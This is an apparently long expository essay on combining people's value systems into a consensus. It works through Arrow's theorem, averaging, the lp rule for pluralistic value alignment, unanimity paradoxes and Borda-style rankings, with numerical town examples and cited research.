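Ana gives security a weight of 0.6 and liberty 0.3. Dividing both by 30 and adding 0.49 turns them into 0.51 and 0.50. A suitable stretch and shift can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. Suppose the collective order of security and liberty must depend only on members' weights for those two values and stay the same under all such changes. Then it can depend only on how each member orders the two, which is independence for rankings, and the rest of Arrow's proof follows.

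Weights avoid the impossibility because the town fixes their scale. A weight of zero means that a value does not matter, and everyone's weights add up to 1, so nobody can stretch or shift their weights. The town has stipulated that Ana and Ben have equal amounts of importance to hand out, but it still doesn't know whether they care equally about morality. Observing Ana's decisions couldn't confirm the total either, because if she doubled all her weights, every action's score would double, and she would still favour the same actions and rank them in the same order.

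The total of 1 is easier to defend as a rule of fairness, similar to giving everyone one vote. Other rules of this kind are possible, and the choice can change the outcome. Take only Ana and a fourth resident, Dev. The town could make each person's weights add up to 1, or it could set each person's highest weight at 1 and keep the proportions:

| Scale | Resident | Security | Liberty | Fairness |
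|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | Ana | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| | Dev | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| | Average | **0.40** | 0.375 | 0.225 |
| Highest weight is 1 | Ana | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| | Dev | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| | Average | 0.72 | **0.75** | 0.47 |

Security wins on the first scale and liberty on the second, although neither resident has changed their mind. Dev spreads his weight more evenly than Ana, so on the first scale the gaps between his values are smaller and he has less influence over their order.

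One argument for the first scale is that it can keep a person's other weights steady when a value is split. If the town splits security into two labels and Ana gives 0.3 to each, her weight for liberty stays at 0.3 on the first scale. On the second scale it jumps from 0.5 to 1, because her highest weight is now only 0.3. However, the first scale is also sensitive to changes in the list. If the town adds a value that only Dev cares about, his weights for the other values have to shrink and Ana's don't.

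Multiplying the members' weights instead of adding them makes the order of the values independent of each member's choice of scale. The products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for security and 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135 for liberty, so liberty wins. Doubling all of Ana's weights would double every product and leave the order unchanged. Sen's result does not exclude this method, because it applies when people can shift their zero point as well as stretch their scale, and a moral weight of zero plausibly means the same thing for everyone.

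But multiplying lets a single resident who gives a value zero reduce its product to zero, even if everyone else thinks it matters most. The products also don't add up to 1. *Settling the Score* discusses a family of rules that combine the numbers for each option separately, using the average, maximum, minimum, median or geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product), and then divide each result by the total. If each member's weights add up to 1, the averages do too, but each of the other rules needs the division for some profiles. When a rule needs it, security's final weight also depends on what members think of liberty and fairness.

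Averaging also follows from an axiom about subgroups. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, keep each member's outlook fixed and vary who belongs to the group. If two groups with no members in common both rate one option at least as high as another, and one of them rates it strictly higher, the combined group must rate it strictly higher too. If the members' outlooks are varied enough, every subgroup's consensus must then be a weighted average, and any two members must have the same relative weights in every subgroup that includes them both. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but it needs a common scale, which comes from having everyone give the same score to one reference option.

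### The ℓp rule

The rule that researchers designed for value systems is more general than averaging. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, define the consensus as the value system closest to the members'. Let $x_i[k]$ be the $k$th number in member $i$'s value system, $s[k]$ the corresponding number in the consensus, and $c_i$ the member's influence. The distance to minimise is

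$$U_p = \left(\sum_i c_i \sum_k \big|x_i[k]-s[k]\big|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

The designer chooses $p$, which can be any number from 1 upwards. As $p$ grows, large distances count for more. At $p = \infty$, only the largest distance counts, and the influences $c_i$ drop out of the formula.

The rule applies this formula twice. It first combines the members' judgement functions, which give scores for doing and for not doing each action under each value. It then combines the members' preferences between values, which the 2022 version represents as comparisons of two values at a time, graded from 0 to 1. A grade of 0.75 for security over liberty means a fairly strong preference for security, and 0.5 means indifference. The 2024 version extends the formula to other formats, including lists of ranking positions.

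For any finite $p$, the total distance is smallest when each number is as close as possible to the members' versions of that number, so the rule can treat every number separately. With equal influence, three settings have familiar names:

| Setting | Consensus for a single number | For 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | median | 0.30 |
| $p = 2$ | mean | 0.33 |
| $p = \infty$ | midpoint between the lowest and highest | 0.35 |

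Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that $p = 2$ always gives the mean, weighted by influence. For a single number, the rule minimises $\sum_i c_i(x_i - s)^2$. The slope of this sum is zero when $\sum_i c_i(x_i - s) = 0$, so $s$ is the weighted mean. They call $p = 1$ utilitarian and $p = \infty$ egalitarian. Whether a choice of $p$ is fair is a separate question from what its formal properties are.

If the town applies the formula to weights that add up to 1, the averaging theorem singles out $p = 2$. For example, if three residents each give their whole weight to a different value, each value has one weight of 1 and two of 0. At $p = 2$ each value gets the mean, 0.33, and the three means add up to 1. At $p = 1$ each gets the median, which is 0. At $p = 3$ each gets 0.41, for a total of 1.24, and at $p = \infty$ each gets 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

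The designer can require the consensus weights to add up to 1, but then the rule must set them jointly. In the profile of Ana, Ben and Chloe, every median is 0.3, so the total is 0.9. At $p = 1$, the distance is the same whether the missing 0.1 goes to one of the three values or is split among them. A tie-break that treats all residents equally and all values equally must give each value a weight of 1/3.

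If Ben changes his weights to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and Chloe changes hers to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the medians become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1 without adjustment. Security's weight falls from 0.33 to 0.30, although no resident has changed their weight for it. The rule therefore violates independence for weights, as the theorem implies it must.

### Cycles return when the rule compares values in pairs

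The 2022 version works with pairwise comparisons of values, and its formula does not guarantee that the resulting comparisons are consistent with one another. Whether they are depends on $p$ and on what the residents submit.

Let Ana, Ben and Chloe first submit only their rankings, with a grade of 1 for the value they put higher and 0 for the value they put lower. Alternatively, let them submit grades based on their weights, adding half the difference between the two weights to 0.5. Ana's grade for security over liberty is then 0.5 + (0.6 - 0.3)/2 = 0.65. The collective grade is the same for security over liberty, liberty over fairness and fairness over security, because the profile is symmetrical:

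| Setting | From rankings | From weights |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 1.00: cycle | 0.60: cycle |
| $p = 2$ | 0.67: cycle | 0.50: indifference |
| $p = \infty$ | 0.50: indifference | 0.45: cycle in the opposite direction |

With rankings alone, $p = 1$ reproduces the majority's verdicts and $p = 2$ reproduces the share of residents on each side, so both keep the cycle. At $p = \infty$, one dissenter sets any pair's grade to 0.5, even if 999 other residents agree. This avoids the cycle but makes the grades almost uninformative in a large town.

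When grades are based on weights, only averaging ($p = 2$) guarantees that the collective grades fit a single set of collective weights, because the average difference between two weights equals the difference between their averages. Medians and midpoints lack this property. Submitting numbers is therefore not enough to escape the impossibility. Each person's numbers must also measure strength consistently, and the rule must preserve that consistency.

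García-Lapresta and Llamazares's *Aggregation of fuzzy preferences* (2000) characterises averaging for graded comparisons like these. It assumes a strong form of neutrality, under which the collective grade for a pair depends only on the members' grades for that pair, and the same formula applies to every pair. Among such rules, the equal average is the only one that is anonymous, unanimous and decomposable. A rule is unanimous if the group adopts any grade that every member submits. It is decomposable if the collective grade is the sum of the grades the group would reach by counting each member's grade in turn with everyone else's set to 0.

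Decomposability is a strong assumption, close to assuming addition itself. With weights, additivity followed from the fixed total and the presence of a third value. A graded comparison has only two numbers, the grade for security over liberty and the grade for liberty over security, and they must add up to 1. As in the two-value case, other rules are therefore also possible, including the median when the number of members is odd. García-Lapresta and Llamazares study a large class of alternatives, the quasi-arithmetic means, which transform each grade, average the results and reverse the transformation.

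They also prove that any rule in this class whose opposite grades add up to 1 agrees with simple majority when people submit only 0, 0.5 or 1, so the same cycles can occur. With finer grades, the average can overrule a majority. In their example, three people prefer the first option with a grade of 0.6, and two prefer the second with a grade of 0.9. The first option wins a majority vote by three to two, but the second has the higher average grade, 0.6 to 0.4.

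### Unanimity and valid judgements under the ℓp rule

At any finite $p$, the consensus for each number lies between the lowest and highest numbers that members submitted, unless the designer adds further requirements. If everyone prefers security to tradition, security therefore ranks above tradition in the consensus. The formula does not guarantee this at $p = \infty$, because it depends only on the largest distance anywhere in the table. Suppose that everyone gives security a grade of 0.6 over tradition, but some members give liberty a grade of 1 over fairness and others give it 0. Any consensus on liberty and fairness will then be at least 0.5 away from somebody's grade. The collective grade for security over tradition can therefore be anything from 0.1 to 1 without increasing the largest distance, and any grade below 0.5 places tradition above security, contrary to everyone's preference.

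The 2022 results, for 34 European countries, show a mild case of this looseness. National judgements of divorce under the value of permissiveness range from -0.45 to 0.76, with a midpoint of 0.155, but the published consensus at $p = \infty$ is 0.234. Countries disagreed more about adoption by homosexual couples, so any figure for divorce between about -0.02 and 0.33 was equally good. A designer can avoid the problem by taking the midpoint for each judgement separately.

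The mean causes a different difficulty in the first step, where the rule combines judgements, because the mean of two valid judgement functions may not be valid. In the definition by Abia and colleagues, a value can't count both doing and not doing an action as good. Suppose one resident scores donating a kidney to a stranger +1 under benevolence and keeping it 0. Another thinks he owes his health to his children, and scores donating 0 and keeping the kidney +1. Both judgements are permissible, but their mean is 0.5 for each option, which the definition forbids.

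The median avoids this if the number of members is odd. Both medians can be positive only if more than half the members approve of donating and more than half approve of keeping. At least one member would then approve of both, which the definition also rules out for individuals. Lera-Leri and colleagues (2022) don't impose this restriction, but in their European data they set the score for not doing an action to the negative of the score for doing it, and averaging preserves that relation.

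A designer who accepts the restriction therefore has a reason to use $p = 1$ for judgements and $p = 2$ for weights, which the two separate steps make possible. Lera-Leri and colleagues also want to be able to choose a different $p$ for each step, but for another reason. In their data, the same $p$ could lean towards the egalitarian result for judgements and towards the utilitarian one for preferences.

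Lera-Leri and colleagues (2024) say they chose this family of rules partly because its axioms had already been studied. Much of that research is by Jacinto González-Pachón and Carlos Romero, who developed the underlying distance formula for preferences in general. Their 2015 paper, *Properties underlying a preference aggregator based on satisficing logic*, analyses decisiveness (whether the rule always reaches a result), neutrality, anonymity, monotonicity and unanimity. Not every version of the rule has all these properties. For example, anonymity requires equal influence at any finite $p$, so Lera-Leri and colleagues give it up when they weight countries by population.

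González-Pachón and Romero handle a missing property by writing it as an algebraic constraint. If some consensus satisfies the constraint, the rule picks the closest one that does. If none does, the designer can turn the constraint into a goal that the consensus meets as far as possible.

Independence is not among the properties they name, and constraints such as transitivity can make it fail. If residents submit only rankings, setting $p = 1$ and requiring the consensus to be a ranking too gives the Kemeny rule, which violates independence.

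## If everyone approves of an action for different reasons, must the group approve of it?

If the members agree on how the action scores under each value and differ only in how they weight the values, the group should approve of it. If they also disagree about the scores, their approval may rest on beliefs that can't all be true, so the group has less reason to follow their verdict. In both cases, well-known aggregation rules can go against a unanimous verdict, even if they satisfy value-level unanimity.

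### When judgements differ

The town is considering whether to let residents carry guns in public. Ella cares mostly about security. She thinks armed residents would deter criminals, but would also intimidate people and so make them less free. Farid cares mostly about liberty. He thinks carrying a gun is a freedom worth having, but he expects it to lead to more shootings.

| | Weight of security | Weight of liberty | Guns under security | Guns under liberty | Score |
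|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.5 | -1 | +0.2 |
| Farid | 0.2 | 0.8 | -1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Consensus | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.25 |

The consensus averages the weights and the judgements separately. Ella and Farid both favour the proposal, but their consensus is against it. Value-level unanimity places no constraint on the consensus here, because Ella and Farid rank the two values in opposite orders.

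Each of them gives most weight to the value under which guns look good to them, and separate averaging loses that connection. In general,

$$\text{average of members' scores} = \text{score of the averages} + \sum_v \text{cov}(w_v, j_v).$$

The covariance of a value is positive if the members who give it more weight also judge the action more favourably under it. Here it is 0.225 for each of the two values, which adds up to 0.45, so 0.2 = -0.25 + 0.45. If all members have the same weights or make the same judgements, the covariances are zero, and averaging weights and judgements separately preserves unanimity.

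A different way of combining the weights would not help. Suppose Ella and Farid both change their weights to 0.5 and 0.5 but keep their judgements, so each now scores the proposal -0.25. If the rule for weights satisfies anonymity and neutrality, it must give each value 0.5 both before and after the change, because the two values are symmetrical in both profiles. If the town combines the judgements without looking at the weights, the combined judgements also stay the same. The proposal therefore gets the same collective score whether both residents favour it or both oppose it.

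### When judgements are shared

Unanimity can also fail when everyone agrees on the judgements. Grace, Hugo and Iris are voting on an annual fireworks display. All three judge it +1 under tradition, beauty and enjoyment, and -0.4 under security, thrift and sustainability.

| | Tradition | Beauty | Enjoyment | Security | Thrift | Sustainability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | +0.07 |
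| Hugo | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | +0.07 |
| Iris | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | +0.07 |
| Consensus at $p = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | -0.4 |

At $p = 1$, the ℓp rule gives each value its median weight. Each resident has one reason for the fireworks that the other two don't share, so the median discards it, much as a majority vote would. Two residents share each reason against the fireworks, so the median keeps it. Averaging the weights instead would have given the display a score of 0.07, the same as each resident's own score.

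Averaging is safe here for a general reason. With shared judgements, action-level unanimity holds for every possible action exactly when the consensus weights are a weighted average of the members' weights. ("Every possible action" means that any combination of judgements between -1 and +1 might come up.)

One half of the proof follows from how averages work. If the consensus weights are a weighted average of the members' weights, the consensus score of any action is the same weighted average of the members' scores. When every member approves of an action, all their scores for it are positive, so the consensus score is positive too.

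The other half is easiest to picture with three values. Each person's weights add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The weighted averages of the members' points fill the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them.

1. If the consensus lies outside this shape, one can draw a straight line with the consensus on one side and all the members on the other.
2. Such a line consists of the points where $\sum_v b_v w_v = t$, for some numbers $b_v$ and $t$. Since the weights add up to 1, this is the same as $\sum_v (b_v - t) w_v = 0$.
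3. Choose the signs so that the members are on the positive side, and shrink the numbers $b_v - t$ until they all lie between -1 and +1. They are now the judgements of a possible action, which every member favours and the consensus opposes.

With more values, the line becomes a flat surface. In the fireworks example, tradition, beauty and enjoyment together have 2/7 of the total weight, or about 0.29, everywhere on this surface. Their combined weight is 0.33 for each resident and zero in the consensus.

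This condition lets each member's share of influence change from profile to profile, so it is weaker than the averaging theorem, which fixes those shares. With only two values, any consensus weight between the lowest and highest individual weights is a weighted average of them, so the median satisfies the condition.

Action-level unanimity for every possible action also implies value-level unanimity. Suppose an action scores +1 under security, -1 under tradition and 0 under everything else. A person favours it exactly when they give security more weight than tradition, so if everyone gives security more weight, the consensus must too. The implication can fail when the town looks only at a short list of actual proposals. If everyone gives security 0.6 and liberty 0.4, and every proposal scores above 0 under both, a consensus with those weights reversed would still approve of every proposal,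 even though it ranks liberty above security and everyone in the town does the opposite.

### Spurious unanimity

Economists rarely question the Pareto principle, which holds that society should follow unanimous preferences. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that it is much too broad. He calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but have different reasons for it.

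In one of Mongin's examples, a bridge could connect a poor country to a fast-growing neighbour. Everyone knows that the bridge would end the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. What Mongin calls the cynics welcome the end of the traditional way of life but regret the added convenience, because they think the poor will demand more political participation once they are better off. The sentimentalists regret losing the traditional way of life but welcome the convenience. Each group thinks the effect it welcomes outweighs the one it regrets, so everyone supports the bridge.

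Mongin argues that anyone who judges on behalf of society needs a reason to prefer the bridge, and that people's preference for it doesn't count as one. The reason has to come from the members' own reasons, which conflict. Choosing between them requires a further principle that unanimity doesn't supply. He concludes only that the agreement doesn't settle the matter, not that society should reject the bridge.

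This argument is less convincing when the group is looking for a compromise between value systems. Suppose everyone agrees that the bridge does well on modernity and comfort, and badly on order and tradition. The cynics give weight only to modernity and order, and the sentimentalists only to tradition and comfort. Both groups approve of the bridge, so every weighted average of their outlooks favours it too. To oppose it, society would have to combine the cynics' fear of disorder with the sentimentalists' love of tradition and play down what each group likes about the bridge, an outlook that nobody in the country holds. Mongin is right that unanimity alone doesn't make the bridge a good idea, but a group that has agreed to compromise already has a principle for weighing its members' reasons, and any weighted average gives the same answer.

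The same reply works for the fireworks. It doesn't work for the guns if Ella and Farid disagree about facts, because their agreement then depends on who is mistaken. These are the scores they would give if they kept their weights and learned the truth:

| Who is right | Ella's score | Farid's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ella, about both values | +0.2 | -0.7 |
| Farid, about both values | -0.7 | +0.2 |
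| Ella about security, Farid about liberty | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Farid about security, Ella about liberty | -1 | -1 |

Both would still approve in only one of the four cases. The town has a much weaker reason to follow this agreement than the one about fireworks.

### Restricting the axiom to shared beliefs

Economists have studied the same problem in decisions under uncertainty. A person's probabilities correspond to the weights, and their utilities, numbers for how good each outcome is, correspond to the judgements. Each person ranks options by multiplying each outcome's probability by its utility and adding up the results.

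Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who may fight a duel at dawn. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at -5, and each is 85 per cent sure that he will win. Each therefore prefers the duel, which has an expected value to him of 0.85 × 1 - 0.15 × 5 = 0.10. If society averages their beliefs and their utilities, it gives each man an even chance of winning and values either result at -2. Society should then prefer no duel, although both men prefer to fight.

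Gilboa and his co-authors credit Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser with a 1979 impossibility theorem. Under certain conditions, no rule can combine people's probabilities separately from their utilities, respect every unanimous preference and avoid dictatorship. In Mongin's 1995 version, the dictator may be a person whose probabilities society adopts or one whose utilities it adopts. The argument about Ella and Farid's changing weights is related to these results but more limited.

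Gilboa and colleagues respond by restricting the axiom to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If all members are indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this holds exactly when society's probabilities and its utilities are each a linear combination of the members'. Ruling out negative weights requires further conditions. The part about utilities follows from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem for people who share the same probabilities, and it resembles the weighted-average condition for shared judgements.

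For value systems, the restricted axiom would require the consensus to favour an action if everyone favours it and agrees on its score under each value. Separate averaging satisfies this. The ℓp rule at $p = 1$ still violates it, because the fireworks meet both conditions but its consensus does not favour them. The weaker axiom therefore still distinguishes between rules, although it does not apply to the guns.

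One could also require agreement on the weights. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses a principle that Danan and others proposed in 2016, which respects unanimity when people have the same tastes about the relevant outcomes, even if their beliefs differ. If Ella and Farid had the same weights and differed only in their judgements, separate averaging would again preserve their verdict.

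Both sides have objected to these restrictions. Billot and Vergopoulos (2014) find it puzzling that society could contradict what all its members want. The town would certainly owe Ella and Farid an explanation, and the best one is that their reasons can't both be right.

Mongin thinks the restriction doesn't go far enough, because people can agree on a probability and still mislead an observer. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains mostly black balls and a few white ones, put it back and keep the result to themselves. Each then tells an observer that the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd than even. The other person probably drew a black ball, so someone who drew white would say odd and someone who drew black would say even. The observer can therefore work out that both balls were white and that the total is even. The two people would also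 change their minds if they heard each other's answers.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition can commit society to a preference that every member would give up if they pooled their private information. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would also know enough to pool that information.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a different restriction in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They count unanimity only if some common belief could support everyone's preference. They reason that tastes cannot be wrong, while conflicting beliefs suggest that somebody is mistaken. The duel fails this test because no single probability of victory would make both men want to fight.

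Applied directly to judgements, the test would exclude nothing, because anyone would favour an action if they judged that it scored +1 under every value. The town would have to limit which common judgements it counts. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* does this for probabilities by counting only beliefs that society can regard as reasonable. If the town accepts only mixtures of Ella's and Farid's judgement functions, the guns fail the test, because Ella's and Farid's scores add up to -0.5 under any such mixture, so at least one of them would oppose the guns.

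### Combining reasons or combining verdicts

The town could avoid the problem by combining people's verdicts on each action and ignoring their reasons. Ella and Farid both score the guns 0.2, so the average is 0.2 and the group approves. Philosophers know this choice from the discursive dilemma. In this example, the town will install a camera only if it would reduce crime and the footage would be safe:

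| | Reduces crime? | Footage safe? | Install? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | yes | yes | yes |
| Hugo | yes | no | no |
| Iris | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The town installs the camera if it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from the results, but not if it votes on the conclusion directly. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule for linked questions like these, majority voting included, can accept every consistent set of answers, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective answers.

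In a variant, any one of three reasons would justify an action, and each resident accepts a different one. Everyone then supports the action, even though a majority rejects each reason for it. The fireworks example is a numerical version of this case.

Combining verdicts by averaging scores always respects unanimity, and it can also take account of reasons that nobody has listed. *A model to support collective reasoning* (Ganzer, Criado and colleagues, 2020) describes a debate about building a sports centre, in which the one listed consideration is that it would destroy the neighbourhood's character. A student doesn't care about that but opposes the centre because he wouldn't use it. His opinion of the listed consideration doesn't reveal that opposition. The paper's model therefore records both a person's direct opinion of a proposal and the indirect opinion that follows from their view of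 the reasons, and lets the designer decide how much to rely on each.

But an average of verdicts includes no explanation, and the town can't use it to decide on a proposal that nobody has scored yet. Explaining verdicts and deciding on new proposals were the main reasons for wanting a consensus value system.

A compromise is possible. The town can average the weights as before, but when it averages the judgements under a value, it can give more influence to the people who care more about that value:

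$$j_v(a) = \frac{\sum_i w_{i,v} \, j_{i,v}(a)}{\sum_i w_{i,v}}.$$

For the guns, the judgement under security becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (-1) = 0.2. The judgement under liberty is also 0.2, and so is the total score. The consensus score is the average of the members' scores for every action, because multiplying the formula by a value's average weight gives the average of the members' own products. The town can still give a value system as its explanation.

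The drawback is that people who care most about security get most of the say in how actions score on security. That seems reasonable if the question is what security means to the people who value it, but wrong if the question is whether guns prevent crime, since caring about security doesn't make Ella better informed.

### Testing both routes on arguments

Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, compare two ways to aggregate people's views in a model of debates. Each argument in the model appeals to one value, and some arguments attack others. A person disregards an attack if they rank the attacked argument's value above the attacker's, so people who hear the same debate can accept different attacks. The group can combine its members' rankings of values and then work out which attacks succeed, or it can combine their opinions about the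 attacks directly.

If a group combines its members' opinions about attacks, the result may not fit any ranking of values. For example, three arguments might appeal to three different values, with the first attacking the second, the second attacking the third and the third attacking the first. If three people each accept only one attack, and each accepts a different one, a majority rejects every attack. To justify this, a ranking would have to put the second value above the first, the third above the second and the first above the third, which is a Condorcet cycle. Lisowski and colleagues use Arrow's theorem to show that any rule for combining attacks whose results always fit some ranking must violate unanimity, violate independence or be a dictatorship.

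If the group combines rankings first, the result always has an explanation, but it can depend on details that never mattered to anyone's view of the debate. Lisowski and colleagues give an example from a debate about banning diesel cars. One expert's opinions about the attacks fit two rankings, which differ only in whether social fairness comes above infrastructure efficiency. The three experts combine their rankings with the Borda rule, which gives a value points according to its position in each ranking. With the first ranking, the group accepts the objection that artisans can't afford new cars. With the second, social fairness ties with environmental responsibility and loses the tie-break, so the group disregards the objection. Only rules that satisfy independence avoid this dependence, so with three or more values, Arrow's theorem leaves only dictatorships among the unanimous rules.

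Lisowski and colleagues also propose a combined method. It recovers a ranking of values from the attacks each person accepts, combines these rankings and derives the collective attacks from the result. For a definite outcome, the group must fix in advance which value each argument appeals to and which ranking to choose when several fit. The method then satisfies unanimity if the rule for combining rankings does, meaning that the group accepts any attack that everyone accepts. This is possible because each attack depends on just one pair of values, so nobody has to trade several values off against one another, as the residents did with the fireworks.

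But a group that respects unanimous judgments about attacks can still reject a conclusion that everyone accepts. Suppose the case for a car ban is based on clean air, an objection about costs is based on prosperity, and three replies to the objection are based on health, fairness and tradition. Each of three residents ranks a different one of those last three values first and prosperity second. Each therefore accepts one of the replies, dismisses the objection and supports the ban. But two of the three rank prosperity above health, two rank it above fairness and two rank it above tradition. If the group follows the majority on each comparison, it rejects all three replies, so the objection stands and the ban fails.

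### When people mean different things by a value

Ella and Farid may disagree about the effects of guns, or they may mean different things by "security" and "liberty". The same is true of the two people in Abia and colleagues' example who both put security first but want opposite gun laws. If they score gun ownership +1 and -1 under security, the average is 0. The consensus would rank security first, as they both do, but would be neutral on gun ownership, the question they care about.

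Splitting contested values can solve the problem if the disagreement is about meaning. Instead of two values, the town lists four:

| | Security through self-defence | Security from gun violence | Freedom from intimidation | Freedom to carry a gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of guns | +0.5 | -1 | -1 | +0.5 |
| Ella's weight | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Farid's weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average weight | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

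The consensus score is now 0.2 - 0.1 - 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.2, the same as Ella's and Farid's own scores. After splitting security into two values, Ella and Farid share the same judgements, so averaging is safe. However, this calculation assumes that Ella gives no weight to Farid's kind of security. Once she sees both kinds on a questionnaire, she may find that she cares about both, and splitting can also change the total weight security gets. Abia and colleagues propose listing one value for each cluster of interpretations, which makes identifying the values, the first step of value inference, considerably harder.

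If people disagree about facts, splitting the value in two hides their disagreement without resolving it. When Ella and Farid both take security to mean that fewer people get hurt, they share one value, and at least one of them is wrong about how guns affect the number of people hurt.

Abia and colleagues suggest leaving a contested value out of the consensus when a measure of spread, such as the variance, exceeds a threshold. In the gun example, Ella's and Farid's judgements are 1.5 apart under both values, so any such threshold would remove both values or neither. Removing both would leave the consensus without a judgement about guns. It would also remove security as a value for questions such as street lighting, on which the two may agree completely, unless the town applied the threshold to each action separately.

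When people hold opposite views, Abia and colleagues recommend imposing a single judgement function on everyone. The town would then have to decide whose function to impose. With equal weights for the two values, guns score -0.25 under either Ella's judgements or Farid's, and one of the two residents ends up with a value system that conflicts with what they support.

Another possibility is to produce a separate consensus for each cluster of like-minded people. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm that learns from people's comparisons between courses of action. Their clusters give values different weights but share the same meanings for them. The method therefore assumes that society nearly agrees about meanings, as they think is true in medicine,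 for example. They measure this agreement, which they call coherence, by how often people's comparisons under a value match the shared interpretation of that value. If half the residents made one set of comparisons about guns and half made the opposite set, no shared interpretation could match more than half of the comparisons on average. Low coherence would show that the assumption had failed, but the algorithm would not give the two camps separate meanings of security. Even if it did, the town would still need a way to combine the clusters' verdicts, because it can have only one gun law.

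Residents can also discuss the issue before anyone combines their views. Abia and colleagues point to research suggesting that deliberation can help people agree on the terms of a dispute even when they still disagree about the answer. But deliberation takes time, attracts an unrepresentative group, and can lead people to suppress their doubts or adopt more extreme positions. The Delphi method reduces some of these pressures by collecting opinions anonymously over several rounds and showing participants a summary after each round.

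Deliberation is the only one of these remedies that could correct a factual mistake, and it addresses the problem in Mongin's urn by letting people learn from one another's answers. It could also reverse a unanimous verdict. If Ella and Farid compared their evidence and settled on the average of their judgements, guns would score -0.25 under both values, and both would oppose the proposal, even if neither cared any more or less about security or liberty than before.

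## Should the order of two values depend on what people think of the others?

If people submit weights, the order of two values doesn't need to depend on what they think of the others. If they submit only rankings, the answer is less clear, because where a person ranks the other values can suggest how strongly they prefer one of the two. But a rule that uses this information also makes the order depend on how the town happened to draw up its list of values, which is hard to justify.

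Three different demands are easy to confuse here:

- Independence, for rankings: the collective order of two values depends only on how members order those two.
- List independence: the collective order of two values stays the same when another value joins or leaves the list.
- Splitting independence: dividing one value into two narrower ones does not change how it compares with the other values, or how they compare with one another.

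A single example can break all three. Five residents rank some values, and the town orders the values by their mean position, where 1 is the top:

| Situation | Three residents | Two residents | Mean position of security | Mean position of liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values on the list | security, liberty | liberty, security | **1.4** | 1.6 |
| Privacy joins the list | security, liberty, privacy | liberty, privacy, security | 1.8 | **1.6** |
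| Two residents move privacy to last place | security, liberty, privacy | liberty, security, privacy | **1.4** | 1.6 |

When the two residents move privacy down, security overtakes liberty even though nobody has changed their mind about those two, which violates independence. Adding privacy to the list makes liberty overtake security, which violates list independence. If residents used to count privacy as part of liberty, adding it also splits liberty, and the split moves liberty into first place.

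Ordering values by mean position gives the same result as Borda's rule, which gives a value one point each time a resident ranks another value below it. The ℓp rule of Lera-Leri and colleagues also produces this order if residents submit ranking positions and $p = 2$, because each value's consensus number is then its mean position. Another finite $p$ would not restore independence. If residents have equal influence, the rule would still respect unanimity, rank all the values and have no dictator, so Arrow's theorem would still apply.

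Borda's rule does satisfy independence if people's rankings follow a pattern that *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) calls "hierarchically cyclic", as the rankings of Ana, Ben and Chloe do. Anyone who ranks security above liberty puts it exactly one place higher, and anyone who ranks liberty above security puts it exactly two places higher, so the order alone determines the difference in points. There is no reason to expect a whole town's rankings to be so regular.

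Researchers have applied Borda's rule to standards as well as candidates. Suzuki, Moretti and Aleandri (2025), in *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria*, study a proposal to choose a voting rule by first ranking the axioms it might satisfy. In their example, three voters rank six axioms, and monotonicity comes first with 13 points, one more than an axiom about majority comparisons. One voter ranks the majority axiom third and monotonicity fourth. If she moved the majority axiom to the top, it would win with 14 points, even though she would still rank the two in the same order.

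### When a value leaves the list

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) finds two separate conditions in Arrow's framework. Arrow stated the first, which is that a group choosing from a menu may not use people's preferences about options outside the menu. He assumed the second, menu independence, without stating it. Menu independence means that removing options from the menu does not change how the group ranks the rest. Both conditions are needed to imply that the order of two options depends solely on people's preferences between those two.

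Suppose the five residents have ranked all three values, as in the second row of the table, and the town then drops privacy. The town could delete privacy from everyone's ranking and recalculate the positions. It would then use no opinions about values outside the list, but security would come first, so removing privacy would have changed the order of the other two. Or the town could keep the original positions. Liberty would then stay ahead, as menu independence requires, but only because of what two residents think of privacy, which is no longer on the list. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) call these methods local and global Borda count, respectively, in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*.

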